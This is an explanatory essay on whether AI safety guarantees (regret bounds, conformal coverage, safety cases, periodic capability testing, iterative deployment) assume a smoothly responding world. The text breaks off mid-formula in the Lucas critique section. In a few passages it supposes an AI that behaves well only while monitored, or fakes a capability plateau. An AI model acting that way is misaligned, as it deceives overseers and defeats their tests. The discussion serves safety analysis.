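# Does the World Respond Smoothly to Powerful AI? Testing an Assumption Behind Safety Guarantees

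## What smooth change means

In AI safety, the smoothness assumption is that the conditions a system faces after deployment will stay close to those its developers tested it in, or change slowly enough for the developers to notice and adjust. Many safety guarantees depend on this assumption. A safety guarantee is a theorem, or a structured argument from evidence, that a system's failures will stay below a stated level under certain conditions, usually including, explicitly or not, that the future will resemble the test. Powerful AI makes the assumption harder to rely on, because deploying such a system gives market participants, attackers, governments and the public a reason to change what they do.

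### A fraud detector and its fraudsters

Suppose an online shop trains a fraud detector on last year's payments, when 90% of fraud attempts used stolen card numbers and 10% used hijacked customer accounts. The detector catches 95% of the stolen-card attempts but only 20% of the hijackings, so it misses 12.5% of attempts overall, which the managers accept. Once the detector is in use, fraudsters find their cards declined, and some of them switch to hijacking accounts. By summer, hijackings make up 40% of fraud attempts, and the unchanged detector misses 35% of all attempts.

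Machine-learning researchers call a difference between the data or situations a system was tested on and those it meets in use a distribution shift. Here deployment caused the shift. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written at the travel site Booking.com, describes this as routine for an anti-fraud department. A blocked fraudster tends to modify the attack until it works, so the data shift almost constantly. The paper distinguishes this adversarial drift from natural drift, which would have happened anyway, such as changes due to seasonal buying or the COVID-19 pandemic. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) makes a similar distinction for hospitals. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital runs, whereas a system that predicts who needs urgent care can alter when patients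 arrive.

The two causes usually come mixed. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the mixture as

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = \alpha_t P_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the deployed model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the data that arise in response to it, $P_t$ is the data that outside forces produce in period $t$, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the outside forces. The rule $\mathcal{D}$ that assigns data to each possible model is called the distribution map. If 80% of the shop's fraud attempts come from people who pay no attention to the detector, then a change of detector moves the overall mix only a fifth as far as it would if everybody reacted. Unfortunately the shop sees only the blend. Tax and colleagues list telling the two apart as an unsolved practical problem.

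### Three claims that people run together

Someone who expects AI to arrive gradually may mean that AI capability grows smoothly, with each model a modest step beyond the last. They may instead mean that the world is smooth in time, so that the environment changes only a little from one period to the next. Or they may mean that the world is smooth in the system, so that a small change in what a developer deploys causes only a small change in how everyone else responds. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

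AI capability can improve gradually while its effects on the world change suddenly. Suppose a voice-cloning program improves slightly every month, and banks identify callers by voice. For two years the clones fail the banks' check and nobody reacts. Then one month they pass, and within days fraudsters buy the program and banks abandon the check. A large jump in capability can also change very little at first, as when a model far better than its predecessor spends a year in procurement.

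A world can also look smooth over time merely because nobody has changed the AI deployed in it. Suppose a shop leaves its fraud detector alone for three years, and fraud patterns drift by a point or so a year. The shop can't conclude that fraudsters adapt slowly, because it never tried a different detector to see how they would respond. This seems to me the easiest of the confusions to fall into, since most people would offer a quiet history as evidence of smoothness. Conversely, a pandemic can overturn customers' habits in weeks, even where swapping one detector for a near-identical one would have made no difference to anybody.

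Deployment can also cause gradual change. Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters often adapt gradually, because they do more of what works and less of what fails, while a new release of the shop's own payment page can change the data all at once.

### How far, and how far per nudge

To call a shift small, we need a way to measure the distance between distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When the fraud mix went from 90/10 to 60/40, each outcome's probability changed by 30 percentage points, so the distance is 0.30.

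This distance is useful because it limits how much any event's probability can change, here to 0.30, and that includes the probability that the detector misses. So if stolen-card attempts and hijackings each look the way they did last year, the managers could have known that a shift of this size would leave the miss rate at or below 42.5%, even without knowing which kind of fraud would grow. The actual miss rate was 35%.

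The cap limits changes in probability but doesn't account for costs. A shift of 0.001 is harmless if the new event costs €100 but ruinous if it costs €100 billion. Total variation also ignores how far outcomes move. If every purchase in the shop went from €100 to €101, the total variation distance would be 1, the maximum, because the two distributions would share no outcomes. The Wasserstein-1 or "earth mover's" distance, which multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves, would be only €1. Anyone who offers a guarantee against small shifts therefore has to specify which distance they are using.

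Smoothness in the system compares two distances: how much the response changes, and how much the system changed. A Lipschitz condition puts a ceiling on the ratio:

$$\text{distance}\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le L \cdot \|\theta-\theta'\|$$

The sensitivity is the smallest $L$ that works for every pair of models. Suppose the fraud detector has a strictness dial from 0 to 1, the response is measured in total variation, and $L$ is 3. Turning the dial by 0.01 can then shift the fraud mix by at most 0.03, and turning it by 0.10 can shift it by at most 0.30, the change that spoiled the shop's year. If $L$ is 100 instead, a turn of 0.01 allows a shift of 1, the largest possible. The response is still continuous and the Lipschitz condition still holds, but it no longer rules out any response to a turn of that size, so knowing that the condition holds is of very little use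 without knowing $L$.

Some responses satisfy the condition with a modest number. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of people who game a classifier by adjusting their own data a little, in proportion to the classifier's weights. A small change in the weights then leads to a small change in each person's adjustment.

Cutoffs violate the smoothness assumption. Suppose that card thieves give up on cards once strictness passes 0.70, because beyond that point a stolen number costs more than it earns. Raising strictness from 0.699 to 0.701 then shifts the mix by 0.30, a ratio of 150. Raising it from 0.6999 to 0.7001 gives a ratio of 1,500. The ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks, so no finite $L$ works. Real institutions often use cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, which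 assign extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), calls the continuity of the distribution map "provably false in many practical applications" and says the map becomes discontinuous whenever decision-makers act on a cutoff.

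That last step looks too strong for a whole population. A single pupil's response does jump, but a slight change to the model moves only the pupils near the cutoff across it. If predicted scores are widely spread, the district's graduation figures also change only slightly. The total jumps only if many people are bunched at the same point, one decision covers everybody (such as a regulator's ban), or some people's switching leads others to switch.

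Smoothness over time has to be measured separately. Lee and Zrnic use path length, which adds up how far the best model for each period moves from one period to the next. Twelve monthly moves of 0.01 in the same direction give the same path length as one overnight move of 0.12. A short path length limits how large a jump can be, but it can't distinguish a sudden jump from gradual drift.

### Continuous does not mean slow

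AI capability is itself the clearest example of a steep continuous curve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) described its original data for 2019 to 2025 as "a smooth trend", with the time horizon doubling about every seven months. After METR revised its estimates in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling about every 3.6 months.

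A regulator who reviews safeguards once a year cannot tell steep growth from a sudden jump by comparing two consecutive reviews. If a model handles one-hour tasks at one review and task length doubles every seven months, its successor handles tasks of about 3.3 hours at the next. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, the successor handles ten-hour tasks. Growth is smooth in both cases, but the regulator sees only the endpoints. At either pace, safeguards built for one-hour tasks have been out of date for most of the year.

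Progress can also speed up without a break in the curve, and a review schedule that suited the old pace may not suit the new one. Epoch AI, a research institute, found acceleration on three capability measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train on them easily. It warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). It also reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

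A change is abrupt if it is too large and too fast for the monitoring and correction in place to keep up with, so whether a change is abrupt depends on who has to deal with it. The test is to estimate how much harm builds up between the start of the change and a working correction, and compare it with the harm the operator can absorb.

In fraud detection, most of that time is spent discovering the fraud. Tax and colleagues say that e-commerce companies have the computing power to retrain their models daily, but investigations take from minutes to days, and fraud notifications from outside, such as those from card issuers, take days to weeks. Until they arrive, a new kind of fraud that resembles ordinary shopping leaves no visible trace in the data. Suppose the whole loop takes four weeks and the shop can absorb a 50% rise in losses. Losses that grow by 5% a week will be up 22% by the time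 the correction is made, which is tolerable. Losses that double every week will reach sixteen times their starting level, which is not, although both curves are smooth. If the shop could shorten its loop to two days, losses that double every week would also rise by only 22% before the correction, so the same attack would no longer count as abrupt.

### The debate over continuity

AI safety researchers have argued about continuity for years, mostly with capability in mind. Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) opens with two drawings of a cliff, one a true step and the other a very steep slope. They look alike from a distance, but Kulveit considers them fundamentally different because a slope has points partway up. If capability is continuous, there will be systems that have some tendency to deceive but are bad at it, and developers who keep testing for deception will catch those before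 they encounter a competent deceiver. They can see the slope steepening and slow down or stop. A true step gives them no such warning. Kulveit thinks intuitions about continuity underlie a large share of disagreements about AI safety, and that they are hard to change because they come more from how people do mathematics than from observation.

A commenter objected that a system might go continuously from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that even then the developer chooses whether to keep training, and could stop if oversight were fast enough. Another reader replied that a misaligned system might fake a plateau until it was too late. A third thought what matters is whether the change is "faster than we can effectively respond", not whether it is continuous. The definition of abruptness above is consistent with this view. But Kulveit's point still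 holds, because response speed is partly a choice, and investing in faster responses helps when change is continuous but not when it happens in a single jump.

Progress can also be fast without being discontinuous. In the usage associated with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, progress is discontinuous when it switches to a new mode of growth, which appears as a sudden jump in capability or in its rate of increase. Fast continuous progress needs only a single mode that is steep enough. The two can be hard to tell apart. On a graph of world economic output over ten thousand years, the industrial revolution looks like a sudden jump, yet a single accelerating curve fits the record. The difference matters for oversight because a scheme in which weaker AI systems supervise slightly stronger ones can survive fast continuous growth, where each step stays small however quickly the steps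 come, but fails when capability jumps discontinuously.

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) makes the same distinction using image generators, which went from crude black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photographic ones by late 2018 without any single project leaping ahead. It calls progress continuous if it roughly matches what people would have extrapolated from the past, and concludes that handling problems as they come up is far more workable if progress is continuous.

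Little of this carries over to the world's response. Kulveit notes that if capability grows continuously, politics, geopolitics and daily life have time to become strange before the most powerful systems exist, whereas stories of a sudden leap tend to assume a world much like today's until then. Smooth capability growth may therefore mean that the environment changes more over the period a guarantee has to cover. The world's response is also harder to stop. A developer who dislikes how fast capability is rising can stop the training run, but switching off a deployed system doesn't necessarily undo its effects. If the shop switches its detector off, the fraudsters who learned to hijack accounts still know how.

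## Which safety guarantees depend on slow change

Most safety guarantees don't assume slow drift, although people often say they do. The main theorem about learning in a changing world still holds when there are sudden jumps, as long as they are rare. The standard guarantee for prediction intervals, read strictly, requires that nothing change. Companies' written arguments for releasing a model are looser, and some assume that the world will respond smoothly to the release, which is different from assuming slow drift.

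### Learning while the costs change

Online learning theory studies a learner that makes a decision in each of $T$ rounds, pays a cost, and receives some noisy information about that cost before deciding again. The online shop plays this game if it resets its fraud detector's strictness every day. Let $f_t(x)$ be the cost of decision $x$ in round $t$. Dynamic regret is the total extra cost the learner pays compared with someone who knew every cost in advance and made the best decision each time:

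$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( f_t(x_t) - \min_x f_t(x) \Big)$$

Older theory compares the learner with the best fixed decision. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) shows how weak that comparison can be. Suppose the cost is $x^2$ in the first half of the game and $x^2-2x$ in the second. The best decision is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, while the best fixed decision is 0.5. A learner that always chooses 0.5 therefore matches the benchmark exactly, even though its cost is 0.25 above the minimum in every round.

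To say anything about dynamic regret, they limit how much the costs can change. A variation budget $B$ caps the total:

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_x \big| f_t(x) - f_{t-1}(x) \big| \le B$$

Lee and Zrnic's path length adds up how far the best model moves at each step. The budget instead adds up the largest change in loss across all possible decisions, including ones nobody would make.

For convex (bowl-shaped) costs, with noisy information about their slope, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The exponents come from a trade-off in how long to keep old data. Suppose the learner discards its data every $\Delta$ rounds and starts again. Each fresh start adds about $\sqrt{\Delta}$ to the regret, and there are $T/\Delta$ of them, so relearning adds about $T/\sqrt{\Delta}$ in total. Acting on data up to $\Delta$ rounds old adds about $\Delta B$. The two amounts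 are equal when $\Delta = (T/B)^{2/3}$, and their sum is then of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, a learner with $B = 1$ restarts every 10,000 rounds and has an average regret of 0.01 per round. With $B = 1{,}000$, it restarts every 100 rounds and the average is 0.1. With $B = T$, it restarts every round, so it never learns anything and the average is 1, which guarantees nothing if losses run from 0 to 1. In a world that never changes, the average would be about 0.001, so even a budget of 1 makes it ten times higher.

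Some limit on change over time is essential, whatever the method. Besbes and colleagues prove that if the budget for change grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret of every possible method. When costs can change by a fixed amount in every round, past data never become a reliable guide to current costs. Hallak (2026), in *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization*, proves a similar result for costs that aren't bowl-shaped, where the learner only tries to stay near a point at which small adjustments bring no improvement.

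But the budget, like path length, limits total change, not speed. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, consider this the main advantage of a budget, because one condition covers both slow and abrupt change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, extend the result to bandit problems, in which a learner chooses among several options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. They simulated two options under a budget of 3, once with the change spread over the whole game and once with all of it in the first third. In both cases, regret grew at roughly the predicted rate of $T^{2/3}$. When they let the budget grow almost in proportion to $T$, regret became effectively proportional to $T$.

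For this kind of guarantee, constant slow drift can be harder to handle than rare jumps. If the best option changes only a fixed number of times, existing methods achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. The worse $T^{2/3}$ rate comes from a sequence of many small changes. In each stretch of the game, one option is slightly better than the rest, but by too little for the learner to identify it before another takes its place.

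### Who sets the budget?

A learner usually doesn't know the budget $B$. In *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) show that without this knowledge, their basic method has a regret bound proportional to $(B+1)T^{2/3}$. They call this bound "meaningless" once $B$ reaches about $T^{1/3}$, which is 100 in a game of a million rounds. Their improved method achieves a rate of $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) later achieved the full $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rate without knowing $B$ in advance.

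The method may not need $B$ as an input, which helps the learner. It is less help to anyone who has to approve a deployment, because the size of the regret still depends on $B$. A developer who wants to promise an average regret below 0.1 over the next million decisions has to argue, on grounds other than the algorithm itself, that $B$ will stay below about 1,000.

A guarantee can still hold when responses are reflexive. Besbes and colleagues note in a footnote that their analysis holds even if an opponent picks each new cost after watching everything the learner has done, provided the total change stays within the budget. Cheung and colleagues, by contrast, assume that changes are independent of the learner's actions. Under the first analysis, the shop could keep its guarantee against fraudsters who study its detector, but only if those fraudsters together can't change its costs by more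 than $B$, a limit nobody enforces.

A more serious limitation for safety is that regret is a total, so a low average can include a catastrophe. Suppose a single jump turns the best decision into the worst one, using up a budget of 1. A learner that restarts every 10,000 rounds might stick with that decision for nearly 10,000 rounds, losing 1 each round. Averaged over a million rounds, the loss is about 0.01 per round, which the theorem allows. A shop deciding how strict to be about card payments can recover from these losses. But if the decision is whether to let an AI system operate a power grid unsupervised, there may be no later rounds to average over.

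The theorem also assumes that no single loss exceeds a fixed limit, so it doesn't apply when losses are unbounded. Regret only compares the learner with the best decision available. If every available decision leads to disaster, a learner can have zero regret and still end in disaster.

### Prediction intervals and the data behind them

Conformal prediction puts a guaranteed margin of error around the output of any model, however opaque. Suppose the shop wants a range for tomorrow's fraud losses. It takes 99 past days that it didn't use to train its forecasting model and records how far off the forecast was on each. The 95th smallest of these errors is €4,000, so tomorrow's range is the forecast plus or minus €4,000.

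The guarantee is that the true value $Y$ falls inside the range $C(X)$ with at least the chosen probability:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is 5%, so coverage is at least 95%. If the hundred days are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally probable, then tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds even if the forecasting model is terrible, although the range will then be wide.

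Exchangeability rules out slow drift as well as fast. If fraud losses creep upwards, the last day is more likely than the others to have the largest loss, and the argument no longer works exactly. For example, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) reports a long stretch of Australian electricity data in which ordinary conformal intervals meant to cover the true value 90% of the time did so far less often.

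Fortunately the guarantee weakens by degrees. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, whose main subject is coverage when deployment itself moves the data, prove that

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\alpha - \text{TV}$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the data used for calibration and the data met in use. Falling inside the range is an event, and this distance caps how much the probability of any event can change. At a distance of 0.02, coverage of 95% falls to no less than 93%. At 0.30, the size of the shift in the shop's fraud mix, the floor is 65%, and at 0.5 it is 45%. These are worst cases. A shift that leaves the model's errors alone, for example in a feature the model ignores, costs no coverage at all.

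Slow drift matters when the calibration data themselves span a period of change. Barber and colleagues show that, for independent data, coverage can then fall short of its target by up to twice the calibration points' average distance from today's data. Their method also lets the user give recent points more weight. Suppose the data drift steadily, so that data from $i$ days ago are at a distance of $0.001 \times i$ from today's. With 99 equally weighted days and a 95% target, the bound guarantees coverage of at least about 85%. Giving each day 3% less weight than the day after it raises that minimum to about 89%. The weighting helps only because the recent past resembles the present. If the whole change happened last night, every calibration day is equally out of date, and no choice of weights helps.

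An operator can't easily check how large the distance is. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate without knowing the probability densities involved, and develops other ways to estimate the lost coverage from unlabelled data. Those data don't exist before deployment. A developer can use the inequality to work out how much shift a system could tolerate, but no calibration set can show whether the shift will stay that small, because that depends on what fraudsters, customers and regulators do.

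### Average coverage without a drift assumption

One method does without any assumption about drift. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, widens the range after a miss and narrows it after a success. It does so by adjusting the miss rate $\alpha_t$ that it aims for in round $t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

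Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475, and it takes nineteen successes to reverse that drop.

After $T$ rounds, the frequency of misses is guaranteed to be close to the target. Write $m$ for the number of misses so far. As long as $\alpha_1$, the starting value, is at most one half, the guarantee is

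$$\left| \frac{m}{T} - \alpha \right| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1-\alpha_1}{\gamma}\right)$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 5%, the right-hand side is $191/T$. After 1,000 rounds this allows a deviation of 19 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful, but after 100,000 rounds it allows only 0.2 points. The proof holds however the data arise, even if an adversary chooses them. The method outputs every possible value when $\alpha_t$ is below 0, so it can't miss, and outputs nothing when $\alpha_t$ is above 1, so it can't succeed. This keeps $\alpha_t$ within a bounded range. Since every miss and every success moves $\alpha_t$ by a fixed amount, the total number of misses also stays within a bounded distance of the number implied by the target rate.

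However, this guarantee allows long runs of failure. Suppose the first 3,800 rounds are easy and the method's range contains the true value every time. By then $\alpha_t$ has risen from 0.05 to 1 and the range has shrunk to almost nothing. If conditions then turn hostile, the method can miss 200 times in a row before $\alpha_t$ returns to 0.05. The overall miss rate is 200 in 4,000, which is exactly 5%. In this example, the long quiet period made the eventual break worse because the method kept narrowing the range during it.

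The adaptive method has done better than this on real data. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of twelve stocks and measured coverage over moving two-year windows. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, intervals without the adjustment failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage of the adaptive ones stayed about as close to 90% as chance would allow. They report that the adaptive method performed well on all twelve stocks. But those share prices weren't reacting to the prediction intervals, whereas an attacker who could see the intervals narrow would know when to attack.

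Average coverage can also be uninformative, because a method can reach 95% without using any data if it outputs every possible value in 95 rounds out of 100 and nothing in the other five. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) make this criticism in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* and instead add up how far coverage strays from the target at each moment. They assume independent data and study both a number of abrupt change points and smooth drift with a cap on its total. Their algorithm rebuilds its calibration data when it detects drift, and in both settings it comes close to the best result any method could achieve. This guarantee therefore again depends on an assumption about change, much like the variation budget.

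*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) also limits how far coverage can stray over short periods. Gibbs and Candès's original result of this kind assumed that the size of the shift is known, that the data follow a particular probability model, and that nobody retrains the forecaster. The 2022 method drops all three assumptions, but turning its result into a statement about coverage requires coverage to respond smoothly (in the Lipschitz sense) to the level the method sets. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) concludes that when shifts are large, discontinuous and unknown, only the weaker guarantee of average coverage over the whole data stream remains.

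*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that controlling the average miss rate more tightly makes predictions worse in calm conditions beyond a certain point. Over 10,000 rounds, even a perfect forecaster with a 5% miss rate will have a miss count that typically varies by about 22 around the expected 500. In general, this variation is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. A rule that allows at least this much variation does not make predictions worse, in terms of growth rates, if the world turns out to be stable. A stricter rule forces the method to depart repeatedly from the correct range to keep the miss count within the limit.

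Even a tight bound on average misses may be the wrong target when an early failure can't be repaired. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a limit on misses that must hold after every query, because "good performance later cannot undo an earlier violation". Meeting this limit makes the ranges wider and less informative whenever few allowed misses remain. The limit also applies only to the number of misses, not their size, so a value €100 outside the range counts the same as one €100 million outside it.

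### Safety cases, test schedules and gradual release

Most decisions to release an AI system rest on arguments in prose. *Context disaster*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, illustrates their basic weakness with two barrels. Random draws from barrel A support statistical guarantees about further draws from barrel A but not about draws from barrel B, although they may still be informative about B if the barrels are similar. Likewise, an AI system's good behaviour while it is weak and closely watched does not guarantee good behaviour once it is more capable. A more capable system has more options, and a goal that led to good behaviour when it had few may lead to bad behaviour when it has many. A system might also behave well because it expects its developers to correct it if it does not.

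That last possibility can defeat a guarantee even if the outside world barely changes. Suppose a system misbehaves only when it detects that nobody is monitoring it, and testers always monitor. If monitoring lapses in one use out of a thousand, the total variation distance between testing and deployment could be as small as 0.001. The resulting bound of one misbehaviour per thousand uses still holds, but over a million uses that is a thousand incidents, so even a shift this small may be too large for a guarantee against catastrophe.

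A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Under the definition in the British Ministry of Defence's safety standard, the argument covers a given application in a given operating environment. This limits the conditions in which the argument applies, but does not by itself limit how fast they may change. The shop's managers might accept a detector that misses up to 20% of fraud attempts. At last year's detection rates, the detector stays within that limit as long as hijacked accounts make up no more than 20% of attempts. The safety case would still hold if their share jumped from 5% to 19% overnight, but not if it rose slowly from 19% to 21%.

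The speed of change matters when the operator has to notice that conditions have crossed the boundary. The shop learns of some frauds only weeks later, so its case also needs an argument that losses will stay tolerable in the meantime. A description of the environment written before release can leave out reactions to the release. For example, "hijackings are 10% of attempts" was true of last year's fraudsters, before they could respond to the detector.

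AI companies have also relied on repeated testing with a safety margin. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. The testing was meant to include a sixfold buffer, so that a model that had just passed would stay below the dangerous level until the next test. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a target of testing at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. All three companies have since revised these documents.

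The margin in such a schedule has to exceed the capability growth between two tests, plus any growth while the company prepares its response. The schedule therefore depends on capability growing smoothly enough for one test to be informative about the next few months. Unlike a compute trigger, a calendar trigger allows more progress between tests when progress speeds up. Anthropic's October 2024 revision moved its calendar trigger from three months to six. Over six months, the length of tasks a model can complete grows 1.8-fold at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, and 3.2-fold at the recent pace.

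A compute trigger adjusts to a faster pace of training, but it can fail if capability jumps at a particular scale. Neither kind of trigger includes a safety margin for how the world responds. Before release, a company can measure how well its model helps with cyberattacks, but it can't measure how many people will take up cybercrime because the model exists, even by running the same tests more often.

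Unlike the theorems above, the argument for iterative deployment relies on the world changing in response to AI. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that releasing successively more powerful systems gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Developers also learn from each release and can correct their mistakes while the stakes are lower. If nobody reacted to the early systems, gradual release would achieve little.

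The guarantee therefore requires the world to respond smoothly to changes in the system, so that a small step in what a company releases provokes only a small reaction. It also requires protective responses to arrive before harmful ones have done too much damage. The voice-cloning program meets neither condition, since the banks learned nothing from two years of gradual release before one more small step broke their check.

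A defender of gradual release could reply that a single large release would also have broken the check, along with much else at once. In a world with cutoffs, releasing in small steps does make the jumps come one at a time, though they are just as large, so it is easier to tell which release caused which jump. That helps if the company can undo the damage or learn from it before the next release. It doesn't help if the first cutoff the company crosses is the catastrophic one, or if it releases the next model before the effects of the last have shown up.

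The table sets out what each guarantee needs from the world.

| Guarantee | Kind of smoothness needed | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Low dynamic regret | Total change over time small relative to the number of rounds; rare jumps are allowed | Average regret no longer shrinks, however long the learner runs |
| Ordinary conformal coverage | No change at all for the exact guarantee; a small total variation distance for an approximate one | Coverage can fall by as much as the distance |
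| Weighted conformal coverage | Smooth in time, so that recent data resemble today's | Weighting recent data no longer protects coverage |
| Adaptive conformal inference, long-run average | None | Nothing, but the average allows long runs of misses |
| Coverage close to target at most moments | Few abrupt changes, or a small total amount of drift | Misses can cluster after each change |
| Safety case | Conditions stay within the stated context, or leave it slowly enough for the operator to notice and act | The argument no longer applies to the deployed system |
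| Periodic testing with a margin | Capability grows by less than the margin between tests | A model can pass the dangerous level before anyone tests it |
| Iterative deployment | Smooth in the system, with society adapting before the next release | A small release can cause a large or irreversible change |

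## The Lucas critique: when people change their behaviour because the policy changed

Gradual release depends on people responding gently to each new system. Economists had a similar argument about government policy in the 1970s. Their statistical models forecast the economy well a few quarters ahead, and governments used the same models to choose between policies, assuming that households and firms would behave as before. Robert Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that good forecasts under one policy are no evidence about what would happen under another. Economists now call this the Lucas critique.

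### From choices to coefficients

People do what seems best to them given what they expect, and their expectations depend on government policy, at least once they notice it. The coefficients in an economist's model summarise this behaviour, so they can change when policy changes. A relationship estimated under the old policy may therefore not hold under the new one.

The models Lucas criticised had the form

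$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, b, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is policy, $\varepsilon$ is chance and $b$ is the set of estimated coefficients. Economists tried out different values of $x$ while holding $b$ fixed. Lucas replaced $b$ with $b(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the rule the government follows when it sets $x$. This is close to the distribution map, which assigns data to each deployed model. The critique says that $b$ varies with $\lambda$, but gives no general figure for how much or how fast.

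A policy's effect can depend heavily on how long people expect it to last. Standard estimates of how tax credits affect firms' equipment purchases assumed that firms expected any credit to be permanent. But governments used the credits to fight recessions, so firms had reason to expect them to end and to buy while they lasted. Lucas calculated that if a credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, switching it on raises the amount of equipment firms want by 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. For a credit that comes often and never lasts, the increase is about 7 times the prediction. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas thought a more realistic delay would lower them somewhat.

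Lucas claimed little originality and credited the economists Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, among others. Ragnar Frisch had made the basic point in 1938, and Trygve Haavelmo had discussed it in 1944, a decade before economists proved that a public forecast can sometimes account for its own effect on people's behaviour and still come true. Lucas used the point to criticise the large models that governments relied on at the time.

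The closely related Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control, so some optimization undermines itself. The Lucas critique gives one reason for the breakdown, and it also applies when nobody is targeting a measure.

### Two ways to learn that policy has changed

Lucas's best-known target was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose unemployment $u$ falls by 0.5 points for each point of inflation $\pi$ above the rate people expect, $\pi^e$:

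$$u = u^* - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $u^*$ is unemployment when inflation matches expectations. For years people have expected 2%, and actual inflation has varied around that. The government then raises inflation to 6% for good. The old data predict a lasting fall in unemployment of 2 points.

Under adaptive expectations, people correct part of their error each year. If they correct half, they expect 2% inflation in the first year, 4% in the second and 5% in the third, so unemployment is lower by 2 points, then 1, then 0.5. Under rational expectations, people make the best forecast they can from everything they know, including the government's policy. If the government announces the change and everybody believes it, they expect 6% from the start and unemployment doesn't fall at all. If they only half believe it and expect 4%, unemployment is 1 point lower at first.

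The old relationship fails either way. If people have adaptive expectations, a statistician would see it fade over several years, but if people believe the policy announcement, it is gone before the first figures come in. The critique therefore shows that behaviour depends on policy, but how quickly behaviour changes depends on how people form their expectations.

Lucas thought that people would adapt slowly in most cases, but called the hope that they always would "both false and misleading". Some policies change behaviour immediately. If a government adds an openly temporary surcharge to income tax, people spend a larger share of their remaining income because they expect their income to recover. Slow adaptation can also do damage, because a government that looks only a few quarters ahead will count the fall in unemployment and leave out the worse trade-off that follows.

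When a government changes policy without explanation, people find out gradually and may at first take the change for noise. This can slow their response, but Lucas considered the response in that case impossible to forecast. When the government announces a clear rule, people respond sooner, but economists have some hope of predicting what they will do. An AI developer faces the same choice between a slower response and a more predictable one when it decides whether to roll out a system quietly.

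Exploiting a trade-off can also weaken it. In Lucas's model of the Phillips curve, a seller who sees the price of its product rise can't tell whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are rising. It attributes to real demand a share of the rise equal to

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

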